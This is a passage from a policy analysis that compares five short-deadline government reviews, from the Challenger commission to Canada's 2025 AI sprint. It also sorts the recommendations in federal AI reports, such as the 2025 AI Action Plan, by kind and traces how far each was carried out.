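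A deadline may put the last stage of the work most at risk, in policy reviews as in drug reviews. Carpenter and colleagues suggest, from records of the FDA's advisory committees, that drug reviewers ran out of time in the last stage, when officials settle a drug's label and plan how to manage its risks. In a policy review, the writers would use that stage to check each recommendation with the agency that has to carry it out, and to ask whether it has the staff, money and legal power to do so. Writers who ran out of time could skip these checks and still produce a report that looks complete.

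The fees also paid for more reviewers so the FDA could work faster, and the staff of its drug centre more than doubled between 1981 and 2005. By contrast, the officials on the task force are doing its work on top of their regular jobs.

### The case for setting a date

Without a deadline, there may be no report at all, rather than a less hurried one. People notice when officials neglect their daily duties, but a study of future risks can always be put off another week. Gersen and O'Connell accept that a deadline can make a reluctant agency take useful action. This matters most when the members of a group disagree, as they do on the task force, because those who prefer no new oversight can otherwise get their way by prolonging the discussion.

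Deadlines also affect which work agencies do first. Gersen and O'Connell describe how they shift staff and money away from work without a deadline, which helps if the work with the deadline is more important and does harm otherwise. A president who sets a hundred deadlines at once gives agencies little guidance on what to put first, so the task force's single report is easier to prioritize than any one of the tasks in order 14110 was.

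Deadlines give the White House some control over agencies that know more than it does. The president's staff cannot easily judge whether a plan for testing AI systems is technically sound, but they can see when it is late and ask why. The history of the budget office's guidance suggests that this works when someone close to the president is asking. Deadlines give little control over quality, because staff who could not have written the plan may not notice what is missing from it.

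Speed also matters particularly for AI because a careful two-year study could describe models that nobody uses any more, and some of its recommendations would come too late for the decisions they were meant to inform. Kupor's worry about building policy on a "static set of knowledge" is a reasonable argument for reporting early, and an equally good one for reporting again a year later.

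## Five earlier reviews on short deadlines, from the Challenger accident to Canada's AI sprint

Five earlier reviews had between 30 days and six months to advise a government on a disaster or a fast-moving technology. American presidents ordered four of them, and the fifth dealt with AI policy in Canada. All five could only make recommendations, and their reports came out later than planned.

| Review | Subject | Time allowed | Publication |
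|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers Commission, 1986 | Loss of the space shuttle Challenger | 120 days | Report dated day 123 |
| Cyberspace Policy Review, 2009 | US cybersecurity policy | 60 days | Day 109 |
| Bioethics commission, 2010 | Synthetic biology | Six months | Day 210 |
| Podesta review, 2014 | Big data and privacy | 90 days | Day 104 |
| AI Strategy Task Force, Canada, 2025 | National AI strategy | 30 days | Advice on about day 124, strategy on day 246 |

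The days run from the president's order or request or, for Canada, from the opening of the public consultation on 1 October 2025.

### The Challenger accident, 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Six days later President Ronald Reagan created a commission to investigate. The White House (1986) ordered it to establish the probable cause or causes of the accident and recommend corrective action, and to report within 120 days of the order, by 3 June. The commission dated its report 6 June, exactly 120 days after its members took their oaths, so it may have counted from the swearing-in. The task force's due date has the same ambiguity.

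William Rogers, a former secretary of state and attorney general, chaired the commission. Its 13 members included the astronauts Neil Armstrong and Sally Ride and the physicist Richard Feynman. The executive director came from the White House budget office and recruited 15 experienced investigators from federal agencies and the military, including several FBI agents. The order gave the commission no subpoena power, but this probably mattered little, since most of the important witnesses worked for NASA or for companies that depended on its contracts. The order also directed agency heads to provide whatever information the commission required, as far as the law allowed, and NASA to supply money and staff.

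At first the commission's members expected to oversee NASA's own investigation. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, that changed on 10 February, when they learned in a closed session that Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had initially advised against launching because of the cold. Five days later Rogers announced that the decision process "may have been flawed" and that he had asked NASA to keep anyone involved in that process off its internal investigating teams. From then on the commission ran its own investigation through four panels.

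The commission interviewed more than 160 people and collected almost 6,300 documents. Its accident panel studied film, flight data and wreckage, listed the failures that could have destroyed the shuttle, and used tests to narrow the list. NASA and Thiokol ran the motor tests, so the commission brought in its own rocket specialists to check them. The commission could finish in four months partly because it had one question to answer and about 6,000 people helping: more than 1,300 NASA employees, 1,600 people from other agencies and 3,100 from contractors.

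The Rogers Commission concluded that a joint in the right booster had failed, letting hot gas escape past its rubber seals. It also criticized the decision to launch and what it called NASA's "silent safety program". In the preface to its report, the commission explained that it had read its mandate "somewhat broadly", to cover safety problems that had played no part in the accident, but had not reviewed NASA's budget. It grouped its recommendations under nine headings and asked NASA to report to the president on its progress a year later.

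On 13 June, Reagan ordered NASA to carry out the commission's recommendations and gave it 30 days to explain how and when, according to the Los Angeles Times' *President Asks NASA Report in 30 Days*. NASA answered on 14 July with a plan that set dates for many of the steps. NASA's *Actions to Implement the Recommendations of the Presidential Commission* (1986) shows that some of the work was already well advanced. On 24 March, more than two months before the commission reported, the agency had formed a team to redesign the joint.

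GAO's *Space Shuttle Accident* (October 1987) divided the nine headings into 39 specific recommendations and found that NASA had acted or was acting on the intent of all of them. NASA had departed from the commission's wording in six cases. Some of these changes were arguably improvements, such as having a new safety panel report to the head of NASA's safety office instead of the shuttle programme's manager, which NASA said made the panel more independent. Others look more like refusals. The commission wanted NASA to stop waiving structural inspections and to stop taking parts from one shuttle to supply another, but NASA kept both practices, with closer tracking.

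Shuttles flew again from September 1988, and the redesigned joint never caused another loss. But on 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home, killing seven more astronauts, after insulating foam damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) re-examined NASA's response to Challenger. The Rogers Commission had asked for a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency and independence from the programmes it checked. NASA created the office within weeks, but the board found that this response "did not meet the Commission's intent", because the head of the office lacked direct authority and safety staff still depended on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check.

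GAO had therefore credited NASA with addressing the intent of a recommendation that, in the board's view, NASA never fulfilled. The two judgments differ partly because in 1987 an auditor could see a new office with a new head, but not yet how the office would behave when a launch date was at risk. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that NASA had made many of the other organizational changes, but that its managers later undid them under pressure to cut costs. The Rogers Commission had left the budget out of its review, and the board listed "years of resource constraints" among the causes of the second accident.

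### The Cyberspace Policy Review, 2009

President Barack Obama ordered a review of cybersecurity on 9 February 2009, less than three weeks after taking office. He allowed 60 days for a "comprehensive, 'clean-slate' review" of the government's policies and structures, as quoted in beSpacific's *Cyberspace Policy Review*. It covered everything from technical standards to military operations online, with no single accident to explain.

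Melissa Hathaway, a cybersecurity official at the National Security Council, led a small team of government staff. Because the study was internal, the team could ask agencies for information with the president's backing but could not compel companies to answer. The team finished in mid-April, about a week late, and the White House published the result on 29 May.

Sixty days left little room for original research, so the team turned to people who already had opinions on the subject, including NSTAC, a standing committee of telecommunications executives that advises the president. In a letter of 12 March, NSTAC (2009) answered four specific questions from Hathaway's group, drawing on a "considerable body" of its own earlier work. This approach is sensible when time is short, but it means that a quick review tends to collect existing views, including those of companies with an interest in the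 outcome.

The report made 24 recommendations for the near and medium term. It said Obama should appoint a White House official to coordinate cybersecurity policy, and another to look after privacy and civil liberties. It also said the government should prepare a plan for responding to major incidents, share research data more widely and develop an international strategy. Most of the 24 were instructions to begin or improve something, with no clear point at which the work would be finished.

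In October 2010, sixteen months after publication, GAO found that the administration had partially implemented 22 of the 24 recommendations and fully implemented the other two, which were to appoint the two officials.

The delay in making the first of those appointments held up many of the other recommendations, because the review left it to the new coordinator to assign responsibility for them. Obama did not name Howard Schmidt to the post until December 2009, a delay of seven months according to FCW's *White House slow to implement cybersecurity recommendations, GAO says* (2010). Infosecurity Magazine reported that agency officials told GAO they were moving slowly partly because nobody had told them which tasks were theirs. A GAO director told Government Technology, a trade magazine, that only some of the recommendations had target dates. NASA had produced a plan with dates within five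 weeks of the Challenger report, but sixteen months after the cyber review, GAO was still asking the coordinator to set milestones for the recommendations that lacked them.

Some of the work was still incomplete in September 2012, a later GAO report found. A mechanism for sharing federal research data with companies was not fully developed. The government had written an international strategy but lacked complete measures of whether it was working. "Partially implemented" was accurate in 2010, but it could describe a task that was nearly done or one that an agency had barely started.

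### Synthetic biology, 2010

On 20 May 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced that it had built a complete bacterial genome from chemicals and used it to run a living cell. The same day, Obama asked his bioethics commission to study synthetic biology (the design and construction of biological parts and organisms) and to report within six months. The Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues (2010) describes its task as finding ethical boundaries that would "maximize public benefits and minimize risk", which is a question about values as much as facts.

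Unlike the other four groups, the commission already existed, so its 13 members, most of them academics, did not have to spend the first month hiring staff. They had no power to compel evidence and no authority over the agencies that fund or regulate biology. They worked mainly through three public meetings, where they questioned scientists, ethicists and critics of the technology. They presented draft recommendations at the last meeting, on 16 and 17 November, just before the six-month deadline. The final report followed on 16 December.

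The commission's report contained 18 recommendations. The commission wanted federal agencies to keep analysing the risks, ensure that researchers were trained in ethics, and coordinate their oversight, including oversight of people working in small or home laboratories (Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues' *Presidential Commission on Bioethics Calls for Enhanced Federal Oversight* (2010)). It rejected both a moratorium and "unfettered freedom for scientific exploration" (Scientific American's *US report sets ground rules for artificial life*). The members called their approach "prudent vigilance". Environmental groups thought it too weak. *The President's Bioethics Commission Misses the Mark on Synthetic Biology* (2010), an article that Friends of the Earth republished, called it "a poor substitute for precaution".

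The commission attached an 18-month timetable to several of its recommendations but could not enforce it. Reagan had ordered the agencies to come back with a plan, but Obama did not. The Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institute in Washington, tracked progress instead. In February 2012 it launched a public online scorecard with an entry for each of the 18 recommendations. The scorecard covered efforts outside the government as well as federal ones, according to *The governance of synthetic biology* (2012).

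The scorecard's early entries were poor. The first recommendation was for the White House to lead a review of public funding for the field, which needed no new law and little money. The Center for Genetics and Society noted that the scorecard's entry for the White House read "no activities identified". By July 2012, after the 18 months were up, agencies had started work on some of the recommendations, but the government had not fully addressed any, according to Medical Xpress (2012).

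A scorecard like this costs little, and it lets anyone see which promises have lapsed. It probably had limited influence over agencies because the institute could embarrass them but could not give them orders or money. Because it counted only activities, it also would not have shown whether completing all 18 recommendations made an accident with an engineered organism less likely.

### Big data and privacy, 2014

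The big data review is the closest match to the Super Intelligence Force. Senior officials ran it alongside their ordinary jobs, they had 90 days, and PCAST carried out a study for them. Obama announced the review on 17 January 2014 in a speech about electronic surveillance, seven months after Edward Snowden began to reveal the extent of the government's data collection. But the review looked mainly at how companies and civilian agencies used large sets of personal data. The report came out on 1 May, two weeks late.

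John Podesta, a counselor to the president, led the group. The other members were the secretaries of commerce and energy and Obama's science and economic advisers, according to the report's introduction, which Digital Scholarship reproduces. The group had no investigators and no power to demand a company's records. It learned about commercial data use from published work and from people who chose to talk to it. It heard from companies, academics, privacy advocates and civil rights organizations, partly at public conferences. Data & Society (2014), a research institute, hosted one of these conferences in New York on 17 March with New York University and the White House science office.

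PCAST worked in parallel and published its own report on the technology the same day. It argued that policy should focus more on how organizations use data than on whether they collect it, because collection was becoming almost impossible to avoid. Podesta's report took a similar position. Splitting the work let the officials write about policy without first settling the technical questions themselves, but it also left neither group much time to respond to the other's finished text.

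The White House (2014) said that its review "did not set out to answer every question about big data" and was not meant to produce a comprehensive policy. The review ended with six recommendations, which Government Technology lists. Three were direct requests for legislation, and two more led to bills in Congress.

| Recommendation, May 2014 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Advance a consumer privacy bill of rights | The Commerce Department published a draft bill in February 2015. Congress did not pass it. |
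| Pass a national law on data breaches | Obama proposed a bill in January 2015. Congress did not pass it. |
| Update the 1986 law on the privacy of email | The House passed a bill by 419 votes to 0 in April 2016. The Senate never voted on it. |
| Use data collected in schools only for education | Obama called for a law in January 2015. Members of both parties introduced a bill, which Congress did not pass. |
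| Extend privacy protections to foreigners | The Judicial Redress Act became law in February 2016. |
| Build the expertise to detect discrimination by algorithms | The White House published a further report in May 2016. |

The privacy bill had the longest history. The White House had first published the principles behind it in 2012, so the administration already wanted such a law when the 2014 report came out. In that report, the White House told the Commerce Department to consult and then draft the bill, as ZwillGen's *The White House Big Data Report* (2014) describes. Business groups called the draft too burdensome, privacy groups called it too weak, and it made no progress in Congress, which Obama's party no longer controlled.

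National breach legislation ran into a dispute over whether a federal law should replace stronger state laws. The states acted without Congress, and by 2018 all 50 had a breach notification law.

The email bill shows that broad consensus may not be enough to pass a law. The bill would have required investigators to get a warrant before reading old messages stored by a provider, and the House passed it with no votes against. Some senators wanted to add new surveillance powers for the FBI, and the bill's sponsors withdrew it from committee to prevent that. The House passed it again in February 2017, but the Senate again did not act.

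The one success, the Judicial Redress Act, owed much to European pressure. It lets citizens of designated countries sue in American courts over some misuses of their personal records. The administration badly wanted an agreement with the European Union on sharing police data, and the EU had made such a right a condition. Podesta's report may have helped, but it would be hard to show that the law depended on it.

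The group was close to the president and had a good technical study to accompany its work, but Congress passed only one of the five laws proposed as a result of its recommendations, and a foreign government had demanded that one. This is the least encouraging precedent for any part of the task force's report that needs Congress to act. The recommendation on discrimination needed only White House staff to carry it out, and its visible result was another report.

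### Canada's AI sprint, 2025

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced a task force at a conference in Montreal in September 2025 and gave it 30 days to help shape a new national AI strategy. Members were to submit their ideas in November (Digital Journal's *Canada launches AI Task Force with 30-day sprint for national strategy*). The public could comment from 1 to 31 October, a period the government called a "national sprint". The task force had a broad mandate that covered research, skills, computing infrastructure, safety and the growth of Canadian companies.

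The group had 28 members from universities, industry and other organizations, and it had no power to compel anything. The members' main job was to contribute what they already knew. The law firm Miller Thomson explains that the government assigned them to eight themes and expected them to consult their own networks. They did not have to agree, and they wrote separate reports.

Dozens of organizations and academics objected to the short timetable at once. *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy* (2025) asked the government to keep the consultation open until 2 February 2026 and to make the task force more representative. The government did not extend the consultation. Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the task force's reports did not appear until early February, so the public had to keep to a schedule that the experts' side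 of the process did not. She argues that short deadlines favour people with time and resources to spare.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada still had more than 11,300 respondents, the most in its history, and received 32 reports from the task force, according to its *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). The department used AI to analyse the responses. BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* complains that it put some of the AI's text straight into its summary. The department says human reviewers checked the analysis. Even with AI, the summary took three months. The department published it on 2 February, the date the critics had wanted the consultation extended to.

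The experts' reports ran to nearly 350 pages, which BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force* describes as a "fractured but urgent road map". The members had no joint text, so there is no agreed list of recommendations to score the government against. The department's summary identifies themes, though. Baker McKenzie (2026) picks out calls for safety-focused research, regulation in proportion to risk, Canadian control of infrastructure, and wider AI literacy.

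Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026, seven months after the sprint ended. It aims to create 250,000 AI-related jobs over five years and to raise AI adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034, according to Xinhua's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026). It also promises a public supercomputer and entry-level training for all Canadians. The targets are specific enough to check later, but the parts about risk are less detailed. *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* (Ha, 2026) notes that the strategy came "after months of delay", and *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (Baxter, 2026) calls it "light on timelines and details". Opposition politicians and independent experts made the same complaint to Global News in *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to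 job impacts* (2026).

It is too early to judge whether the government will carry out the strategy, but it seems to have gained very little from the sprint. It saved perhaps three months by closing the consultation early, then took seven months to produce a document that left many of the details for later. A longer consultation might have delayed the strategy further, though officials could have started reading responses before it closed.

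### Narrow and broad mandates compared

Only the Rogers Commission had a narrow, factual question, and on paper the government's response to its recommendations was much better than to the others. NASA was acting on all 39 of them within 17 months. After about the same length of time, the Obama administration had finished two of the 24 cybersecurity recommendations and fully addressed none of the 18 on synthetic biology.

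The real gap is smaller because the scorers used different standards. GAO gave NASA credit for work in progress, including several steps it could not complete until the shuttle flew again. By that standard, the cyber review would also get full credit, since the administration had at least begun all 24 of the review's recommendations.

The commission also had advantages unrelated to its narrow question. Nearly all its recommendations went to one agency, NASA, whose head Reagan could instruct by letter. NASA had grounded its shuttles and badly wanted to fly them again. The big data review, by contrast, needed cooperation from Congress, which had other priorities. Because only one of the five reviews had a narrow mandate, it is impossible to separate the effect of the question from the effect of these circumstances.

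Comparing recommendations within the Challenger report is more informative, because they shared a president, an agency and a deadline. Engineers could fire a redesigned motor on a test stand and see whether the joint held. They had no such test for whether a safety office was independent, and NASA could create such an office on paper in a few weeks without changing the flow of money. I think a factual mandate helps most when people can also test the remedy. It helps much less with recommendations about who should have authority over whom, and a review of AI risk is likely to contain many of those.

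The task force's planned channel for incident reports would be easier to check, because officials could count the reports they receive and compare them with incidents that later become public.

Five cases cannot show how often short reviews succeed. All five are recent or well known, and ignored reviews are harder to find, so these cases probably make short reviews look more influential than they usually are. Statistical studies of many commissions are better evidence of success rates. The five cases also cannot show what governments would have done without the advice. For example, NASA was already replacing the joint, and the White House already wanted a privacy law.

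They also provide little evidence about whether anyone became safer. The shuttle is the best case for measuring this, because accidents are easy to count. NASA lost Challenger on the 25th shuttle flight, then flew 87 successful missions before it lost Columbia on the 113th. That longer run of successes is weak evidence of improvement, because if the risk had been the same on every flight, there would have been about a 40% chance that at least one of the two accidents would fall within the first 25.

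## What federal AI reports contain

The House of Representatives' task force on AI made 89 recommendations in December 2024, and the White House made about a hundred in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. These totals are hard to interpret because an instruction to write new export controls counts the same as an instruction to carry on as before. It helps to sort recommendations by what has to happen next and who has to do it.

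### Six kinds of recommendation

Some recommendations restate current policy. In the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), available in AGORA's online archive of AI laws and policies, the White House told the office that runs federal chip subsidies to "continue focusing on delivering a strong return on investment", which the office could do without changing anything. The instruction to open federal land to data centres is a borderline case. According to the Wilson Center's audit, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the Energy Department had identified 16 possible sites three months before the plan came out. But the plan extended the search to other agencies with a lot of land.

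Other recommendations call for further study. The White House asked the government's statistical agencies to study AI's effect on the labour market using data they already collect. It also asked agencies to "explore the need" for a nationwide Clean Water Act permit for data centres, and said that any such permit should not require builders to notify the government before construction. This second request is a borderline case, because it sets a term of the permit before agencies have studied whether one is needed.

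A recommendation can also assign an agency a task that it already has the legal authority to do. For example, the White House wanted the General Services Administration to build a "procurement toolbox" that would let any agency choose among several AI models. The General Services Administration needed no new law to do this and has since set up the service. The plan's recommendation to "Stabilize the grid of today as much as possible" has the same format, but it hardly counts as an agency task, because it names no agency and private companies own most of the American grid.

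Some recommendations need a law or money from Congress. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a national AI standard that would override some state laws. The Action Plan tells the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF) to "invest" in places to test AI under realistic conditions, but it is less clear who has to act. The agencies can do this themselves if they can move money from other programmes. Otherwise Congress has to provide the money, although the plan does not present this as a request to Congress.

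A report can recommend voluntary action by companies or others outside the government. A 2016 White House report recommended that the AI industry keep the government informed about its progress. Federal purchasing conditions are only partly voluntary. The Action Plan says the government should buy large language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". A developer can refuse and lose the contracts, so the condition is close to a rule only for companies that depend on federal customers.

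Finally, a report can recommend a binding limit on people or companies outside the government, though someone else has to impose it. The White House told the Commerce Department to develop export controls on components of chipmaking machines, which the department can write and enforce under current law. The White House also wanted to require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. This requirement is a borderline case of a binding limit, because a private laboratory without federal money could ignore it.

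These categories overlap because an agency may impose a binding limit under its existing authorities. For consistency, any recommendation for an enforceable limit on outsiders counts as a binding limit, no matter who would write the rule.

The government may impose a binding limit even if a report contains none. In June 2026 the administration used a temporary export control to restrict foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos/Fable system, after the company's partners reported ways around its safety controls. The Action Plan had not called for restricting any American model.

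### The 2016 report on preparing for AI

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* came out in October 2016, three months before President Obama left office. A committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, wrote it after a series of public workshops. Most of its 23 recommendations were for federal agencies, such as releasing more data for training AI, hiring technical experts and funding long-term research. A few were for groups outside government. For instance, the report recommended that universities teach ethics alongside AI and that professional societies help build a mature field of AI safety engineering.

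The committee came closest to proposing a binding limit when it told the Transportation Department to keep developing its rules for automated vehicles and drones. It proposed no comparable rules for AI models in general.

The October report recommended a second report, on automation and jobs, by the end of the year, and the White House published it in December. That left agencies about a month to act on either report under the administration that wrote them. A research strategy released with the October report lasted longer. Trump's officials updated it in 2019 and Biden's in 2023, and the Action Plan called for another edition. Federal AI research evidently had support from both parties, which makes it a safe recommendation.

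### Two reports on dangerous models

Biden's Executive Order 14110 asked for advice on how to handle powerful models that anyone can download and on whether AI could help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) studied AI models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines and remove its safety features. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* drew on 332 public comments and extensive meetings with outside groups.

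NTIA advised against restricting the models available at the time. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, it recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and then act on it, while "preserving the option" to restrict some kinds of weights later. NTIA proposed gathering this evidence through standards, transparency and research, among other means, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted NTIA Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). These recommendations are mostly requests for study and tasks for agencies.

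Waiting is risky because nobody can recall published weights. If evidence of danger arrives after thousands of people have downloaded a model, the government can restrict the next model but not that one. The plan therefore works only if monitoring detects danger before a model is released, for example through testing.

A year later, the Trump administration's Action Plan kept the part of NTIA's advice that developers liked. It encourages open models and leaves the decision to release them "fundamentally up to the developer". Its section on open models directs NTIA to promote them to small and medium-sized businesses, but doesn't assign any agency to monitor when restrictions might become necessary.

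The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to report on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Biden's order called for the report to include recommendations on regulating or overseeing the models that posed them. That was a much more direct request for rules than anything in press accounts of the Super Intelligence Force's charter. The department finished the report in April 2024 and published it that June. In it, the department warned that AI could make such attacks easier to plan and carry out, and that gaps in existing rules on chemical and biological security added to the danger.

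Trump revoked the order seven months after the report's publication. In 2024 the White House science office had also issued a framework under the order for screening purchases of synthetic DNA, and the Wilson Center found that it still applied to federal life-sciences funding in August 2026. Making the framework a condition of grants seems to have protected it better than including it in a report would have.

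### The House task force

The House task force had 24 members, half from each party, and consulted more than 100 experts. It published its 253-page report on 17 December 2024. Iyer and Hendrix (2024), in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, count 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, while the law firm Steptoe counts 85 recommendations in its *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence*. The members admitted that many significant issues "were not fully explored", according to Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases 'Blueprint' for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024).

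Legislators wrote the report, so most of its advice was for Congress, and some of it needed no law. The Washington Times (2024) reported that they wanted the House Armed Services Committee to hold hearings on the military's use of AI and Congress to oversee the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons. A hearing is a borderline case in the six-way scheme because the committee can call one by itself, but it is closer to study than to legislation.

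When it considered whether federal law should override state AI laws, the task force recommended a study of the existing rules. That was probably the most that members of both parties could agree on. Fifteen months later, the administration asked Congress to override state AI laws.

Several other recommendations matched work already under way. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a hearing briefing, describes bills that the committee passed in 2024, while the task force was still working. One would have authorized a government centre to test AI systems. Another, the CREATE AI Act, would have formally established the National AI Research Resource, a national pool of computing power and data for researchers.

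The report came out less than three weeks before that Congress ended, when all unfinished bills lapse. Members reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in 2025, but it was still a bill in January 2026. The NSF had started a pilot of the resource in 2024 and later announced an operations centre. The Wilson Center reports that the programme has supported more than 600 research teams. Researchers got some of the computing power without the law, but a later administration could end the programme more easily than one that Congress had established.

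The House Science Committee notes that many of the 89 recommendations align with the Action Plan, including those on computing power, AI education and testing. This shows agreement between the parties more than one document's influence on the other, since both drew on ideas that had circulated in Congress and the agencies for years.

### The AI Action Plan

David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, and the White House science office developed the Action Plan, according to Good Morning America's *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China* (2025). A January 2025 executive order had given them 180 days to do so. More than 10,000 people and organizations sent comments, but the plan does not identify which comments, if any, changed it.

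The Wilson Center counted 103 recommended actions in the plan, while Good Morning America counted "over 90". The higher figure matches the number of bullet points in the text: 58 on innovation, 29 on infrastructure, and 16 on diplomacy and security. Some bullets contain several tasks. One on retraining workers, for instance, calls for money and two sets of guidance.

The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte calls the plan "nonbinding" in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025). But Trump adopted parts of it on the day of its release by signing three executive orders, which covered political bias in the government's AI, exports of American AI, and permits for data centres. None of the plan's 103 actions calls for Congress to pass a law, so the White House could start work on nearly all of them without waiting for anyone else.

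### Coding the diplomacy and security chapter

The chapter on diplomacy and security is short enough that every recommendation in it can be classified, and it contains most of the plan's actions on testing dangerous models. In the table, a recommendation counts as restating current policy only if an official had already given the same job to the same office.

| Kind | Number | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
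| Restate current policy | 4 | Test frontier models for national security risks; test adversaries' AI systems; build and update security tests (listed twice) |
| Study further | 1 | Explore using location checks on advanced chips |
| Assign a task to an agency | 8 | Assemble AI export packages; argue for US policy in international bodies; improve chip control enforcement; develop protection measures; write a technology diplomacy plan; promote controls among groups of countries; press allies to adopt US controls; recruit AI researchers |
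| Ask Congress for a law or money | 0 | |
| Ask companies to act voluntarily | 1 | Set up data sharing between makers of synthetic DNA |
| Impose a binding limit | 2 | Control exports of chipmaking components; require DNA screening by federally funded institutions |

The four restatements are the most open to dispute. They mainly concern the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, then called CAISI and now CAISSI. In June 2025, a month before the plan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told the centre to evaluate American and foreign AI systems for security risks and to develop the methods with other agencies. Someone who did not know about his announcement would code all four as new tasks, and someone who did might still do so, reasoning that a presidential plan carries more weight than a secretary's statement.

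The bullet about building and updating security tests appears twice in identical words, under frontier models and under biosecurity. A reader could reasonably count it once, for a total of 15.

The export controls could also be classified as either an agency task or a binding limit. Their purpose is to set a binding limit, but the White House told the Commerce Department to "develop" them, and a department can spend years developing a rule without issuing it. Similarly, the White House science office was to convene the DNA companies, but the exchange would need their consent.

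Federal agencies would carry out all 16 actions in the chapter, so a reader who sorted them only by who receives the instruction could count every one as an agency task. A reader who treated promoting controls and arguing for US policy as things the government already did, and the diplomacy plan as a form of study, would count only five. Anyone who publishes a tally like this one should therefore publish the coding rule and the list with it. Only the count for Congress, zero, is the same in all these versions.

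### The plan's first year

By 27 August 2026, thirteen months after the plan's release, the Wilson Center had found the following.

| Status | Actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7 | 7% |
| Partially implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

The audit's standard for "complete" is modest, requiring only a public administrative output such as a document or a procurement vehicle. The audit found most progress where an agency could satisfy a recommendation by issuing something, and less where the result depended on construction, new appropriations or agreement with companies and foreign governments. The 33 unverifiable actions include any that agencies carried out in secret and any they ignored, so nobody outside the government can tell how much of the plan failed.

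The export programme was only partly implemented. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications to sell packages of American AI abroad but had not publicly named any winners. The Energy Department had selected four federal sites for data centres, but the audit found no completed data centre that it could attribute to the plan. The procurement toolbox existed, but federal auditors found that four agencies, including the one that built it, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

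In the diplomacy and security chapter, the restated tasks have progressed further than the binding limits. CAISI has published evaluations of several Chinese models, and the Wilson Center counts its work among the strongest public evidence of progress on national security. The Wilson Center found no new government-wide DNA screening requirement with the enforcement the White House had asked for, and no major revisions to the export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The lack of revisions suggests that the controls on components have made little progress either.

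Sixteen recommendations are too few to establish a pattern, and export controls take longer to write than a test report. But the result is what one would expect if agencies start with the work they already planned to do. A completion rate for the whole plan would then overstate the plan's effect, especially in areas where it changed little.

The plan already proposed actions in all three areas of PCAST's risk study: a centre for sharing information about AI security threats, DNA screening with enforcement, and a research programme on keeping AI under human control. In the February report, the task force could recommend all of these again and appear to be proposing something new. It would do more good by naming who is responsible for each unfinished action and setting a deadline.

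### A privately run task force

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a non-profit that grew out of the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body created by Congress. SCSP ran its own task force with the chipmaker NVIDIA on AI and jobs. AIwire (2025) reported that the task force's final report was due in October 2026, but it came out in December.

SCSP's *AI & The Future of Work* lists the group's chairs as Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, along with an NVIDIA representative and SCSP's president. The members included an OpenAI representative. The Super Intelligence Force has largely left the subject to the Department of Labor.

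SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans* contains 19 recommendations. One is for the Department of Labor to lead a partnership that would combine government and business data on AI and employment. Three concern access to AI, and six concern education, where SCSP wants every college graduate to be fluent in using AI for their subject. Accreditation and federal compliance reviews would reinforce that requirement, making it nearly binding, though on colleges rather than AI developers.

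The remaining nine are mostly about workers and how gains are distributed, and they would need more from Congress than anything in the Action Plan. EconoTimes (2026) lists changes to unemployment insurance, special assistance for workers affected by AI, and portable accounts for training. The group also proposed an AI Prosperity Fund, possibly using revenue from the AI sector, but did not specify an amount or how to raise the money.

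A private group can propose a fund like this without clearing it with the White House budget office, and two of its chairs can introduce bills. But it also has private interests. Subsidized AI accounts and more shared computing would help students and small businesses, and probably increase demand for NVIDIA's chips. They could still be good ideas, but Congress should want an estimate of their benefits from someone who does not sell the chips.

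### How the reports describe risk

To be useful for decisions, a description of risk should cover how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and what result or level of danger would require someone to act. Federal AI reports mostly name the possible harms and leave the rest to later work.

The 2016 committee agreed with the private experts it cited that AI with general, human-like abilities was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term fears about superintelligence should have little influence on current policy. It also recommended that officials watch for technical milestones that would show AI was progressing faster than expected. But it did not decide what the government should do if AI reached those milestones.

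NTIA explained its method most clearly. Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) describes how the agency looked at marginal risk, the extra danger from publishing a model's weights beyond the risks from AI in general. If a criminal can get the same help from a search engine or a closed model, publishing the weights adds little risk. This method sensibly avoids blaming open models for every misuse of AI, but the marginal risk can change quickly because it depends on what closed models can do and how well their safeguards work.

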